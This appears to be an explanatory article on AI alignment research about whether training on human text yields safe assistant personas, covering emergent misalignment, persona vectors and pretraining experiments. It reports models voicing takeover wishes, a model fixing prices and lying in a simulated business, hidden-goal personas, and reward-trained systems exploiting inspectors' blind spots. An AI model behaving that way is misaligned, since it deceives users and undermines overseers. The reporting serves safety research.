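### Training only on science

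In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a specific version of this approach called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to check that the model's internal computation didn't involve other subjects. Without detailed information about people, the model should be much less able to trick them.

Hubinger didn't expect the restriction to be enough. He thought the best possible problem-solver would probably have reasons to act against people, so safety depended on the model never reasoning about the world outside its problems. Even a model that reasoned only about its problems might create other models that reasoned about the outside world. But he thought avoiding human models could make dangerous planning less likely to develop, because modelling an agent such as a human might make a system more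 like an agent.

Hubinger also worried that STEM AI might speed up the invention of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, without helping anyone control it. A system with no knowledge of people might still bring enormous benefits through work on protein folding and nanotechnology, but making other AI systems behave as people want requires thinking about people. He suggested using STEM AI to develop tools that might help indirectly, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, but was unsure whether this would work.

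Narrow scientific systems have been more successful than general ones. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The genome model Evo 2 learned from DNA alone. But Shah expected general scientific reasoning to be much easier to learn from people than from scratch, and the main general-purpose assistants start from human text.

Hubinger's later work also started from predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which he wrote with four colleagues, examines how people can get useful work safely from a predictive model by controlling what it predicts. It sets two conditions for such an approach to be competitive: the model must not be much harder to build than the alternatives, and it must be powerful enough to compete with other AI systems. A system that can't reason about people would fail to meet the second condition in many kinds of work.

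### Assistants as characters

If developers are going to train on human text anyway, they may be able to use what models learn about people. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues claim that predictive training teaches a network to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. They also claim that post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. Chatbot users interact mainly with this character.

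Bayes' rule shows how the selection could work if the network treats each response in post-training as evidence about the character who gave it. Suppose the Assistant is malicious with probability 1% and helpful otherwise. When a user asks for ordinary code, a malicious character inserts a security hole half the time, and a helpful one does so once in 1,000 requests. After one example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 83%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

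Marks and colleagues think exact Bayesian updating is too simple a description of post-training, but they cite experiments with results similar to what it would predict. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on requests that explicitly asked for insecure code didn't become broadly misaligned.

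Training a model on descriptions of a character can also change how it behaves as that character. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Personas inside the network

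Studies of networks' activations suggest that post-training reuses representations of people learned in predictive training. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

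Runjin Chen and colleagues found similar directions in the activations, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training examples and prompt instructions both shifted the model's activations along these directions, and shifting them artificially produced the corresponding behaviour. Lu and colleagues found an "assistant axis" with the Assistant and helpful professional characters near one end. Pushing a model towards the other end made it act as if it were not an AI assistant. The same axis was present in base models, so post-training can't have created it. In those models, it seemed to represent similar human characters.

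If dangerous behaviour comes from human-like traits, developers have a better idea of what to look for. They can train probes to detect ambition, paranoia or resentment, using the many examples in human writing. Garrabrant was less hopeful about monitoring, and expected manipulation to be indistinguishable from legitimate human modelling. Marks and colleagues instead expect a deceptive assistant to have internal states like those the network uses to represent deceptive people in a text. They also warn that the evidence may be biased, because the representations researchers can interpret may be the ones most likely to come from predictive training.

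The theory also suggests how to choose training examples. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. They could train it to reply that it has no instructions or that it can't discuss them. Both replies protect the information, but the first is a lie, so rewarding it should make the Assistant character more dishonest in general. Training an assistant to deny having emotions might similarly teach the network that the Assistant hides what it feels.

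However, human-like behaviour includes human misconduct. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Models can also imitate fictional AI systems that behave badly. When the researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a familiar goal in stories about AI takeover.

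### Behaviour that is hard to explain as a character's

Assistants also make mistakes that people rarely make. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer twice when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. Strings of near-nonsense can make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is simulating a human-like character badly here, as an actor might when given contradictory directions. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any strange behaviour could be explained as a bad simulation.

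One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. A user offered to flip a coin and ask a harmless question about dice if it landed heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with the result, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across variations, it favoured whichever side led to the task the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave about even odds. The post-trained model was therefore no longer purely predicting what a user would write. The Assistant's traits may have affected the model's other predictions, or the network itself may have acquired preferences.

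Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. The network might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, or, at the other extreme, an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could answer most questions as Alice and questions about those games as Bob. It would then mislead users even though neither character was lying, so a probe for dishonest characters might find nothing.

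### Changing the AI characters in the training text

If the persona selection model is right, changing how the training text portrays AI systems should change how the assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most text about AI from one model's data. They added artificial stories, articles and research papers about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations to a second model's data, and similar documents about AI systems behaving badly to a third's. The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

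The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own goals. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

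| Training text | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model trained on little text about AI had never learned how an AI system should handle such situations. Its training data still included human writing on other subjects, so the experiment tests the effect of AI characters, not the effect of avoiding human models.

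The advantage survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Most of the benefit also remained when the researchers added the documents only near the end of predictive training. The bad examples had a less predictable effect, as the model given them throughout its training behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training.

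The models answered only two-choice questions, so their answers may not show much about how they would behave during a long task. Adding the good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment, which, according to the theory, results from selecting a different persona. Good examples may make a good character more likely by default without making it hard to replace.

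### Building a persona from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted the assistant to have. They had another model use it to write first-person reflections in the intended character's voice, then inserted these into about 10% of the training documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. Each reflection responded only to the part of the document before it. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training data.

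A special marker before each reflection showed that the assistant was speaking. The researchers later used the same marker in conversations with users, and trained the model on replies written in the same character. They call this second step persona binding, because it connects the character from predictive training to the assistant that users talk to.

They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. Some models received the reflections throughout predictive training, some only in its final stage, some both times and some not at all. The first two groups learned to predict the same tokens overall, so comparing them tests the effect of timing.

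The larger models with early reflections followed the constitution best. They also chose the risky action less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. The models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others prioritized learning and creativity.

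On these dilemmas, the advantage of early over late reflections grew from about 4 percentage points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones. The advantage of early reflections over none grew from about 2 points to 18. The trend is based on only two model sizes, and the larger models were also trained on more data. For resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones.

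The timing result differs from that of Tice and colleagues, who found that adding documents late worked nearly as well. The two groups added different kinds of text and used different tests. A few late examples may be enough to teach a model which action an AI system should choose in familiar types of situations, while setting its priorities in new situations may take longer. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

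The new character was also easy to lose. The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used replies that matched the reflections. More training on chemistry text raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to 20–60%, depending on the model, but mixing in 5% safety examples prevented this. The values lasted better than the refusals, since the models with early reflections still did better on the dilemmas after the chemistry training.

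Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn during predictive training. Their experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they used one fairly simple kind of post-training on small models. The results do show that early training text can affect a model's later choices in a way that this post-training didn't reproduce.

### Whether imitation can produce dangerous goals

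Even a well-chosen character could be unsafe if learning to imitate people created a hidden planner. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter say they think this is unlikely. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, so training it to imitate people well makes this outcome less likely.

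Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One is Yudkowsky's argument that a system able to simulate a person working out how to achieve a goal must be able to work this out itself. They reply that making a plan is different from carrying it out. A network predicting an engineer might work out which emails the engineer would send to get some computers built. But the computers won't get built unless something sends the emails, and the network only uses the plan to predict the engineer's next words.

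David Krueger suggested that a network might learn "achieve this goal as well as possible" rather than "pursue this goal as a human would", because the first rule may be simpler. Cohen and Hutter answer that the two rules make very different predictions. People write careful papers and build tiny computer chips, but they don't first take over the world to prevent interruptions. A predictor clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice this difference.

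The most worrying possibility is a hidden agent that imitates people during training and pursues its own goals afterwards. Some part of the network would still have to predict what people do. The agent would only decide whether to use those predictions, and a network that always used them would do just as well without it. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect gradient descent to gradually remove the agent, since its other abilities don't improve the predictions. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive and depends partly on how the network is built.

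Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about human extinction, so it doesn't rule out other serious harm. An accurate imitation of a fraudster would still defraud people. They also argue that a model writing a story about an AI takeover couldn't produce a workable plan, because human authors don't have one. This reply seems weaker than their others, since some chess models trained only on weak players' games outplayed those players. But the main limit on their argument is that developers no longer train models only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter regard systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods as much more dangerous, because that training rewards systems for being as competent as possible rather than for resembling people.

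### Reinforcement learning after imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that imitation alone doesn't make a system ruthless. He says AI can achieve impressive things either by copying skilled people or by consequentialism, his term for searching for actions that bring about a desired result. Such a search uses whatever works unless something prevents it. For example, a system meant to make people happy might drug them, and one trained not to lie might learn only to avoid getting caught.

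Byrnes attributes almost all the abilities of current language models to imitation. He thinks systems far beyond human ability will have to rely on consequentialism, whether they are language models or something new, and that they will therefore be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it. As a test, he imagines sealing AI systems in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans starting from the Stone Age invented writing, science and industry with no outside help. To do something similar, the AI systems would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes expects that only a method based on results would keep working for that long, and that it would gradually dilute what the systems had learned from people. A single new discovery by a language model wouldn't settle whether he is right, because his claim is about inventions that build on one another for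 centuries.

A reader objected to Byrnes that people also pursue results, yet their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. The reader suggested that a model that imitated people well enough to copy those instincts might keep them as it learned new things. The reader added that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so evidence about where their abilities came from may soon be out of date. Byrnes replied that models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the general process by which the person learns.

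The evidence on whether human-like traits survive reinforcement learning is mostly informal. Marks and colleagues write that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and that the persona selection model seemed to remain as good a guide to assistants' behaviour as before. They expect that much more post-training could still create goals that don't belong to any persona. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that a simple persona theory shouldn't apply to models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, because they do more than simulate a character. It concedes that Claude kept a somewhat similar persona after such training. Minder and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and Tice and colleagues did not test the kind that rewards correct answers, which many leading developers now use.

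What reinforcement learning rewards probably matters as much as how much of it is used. Training a model only to predict what a transit engineer would write doesn't reward it for fooling the city's inspectors more often than the engineer would. If further training rewards the model each time the inspectors approve a plan, it can get a higher reward by using what it has learned about their blind spots, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared. Rewarding plans that work in a realistic traffic simulation would encourage this much less.
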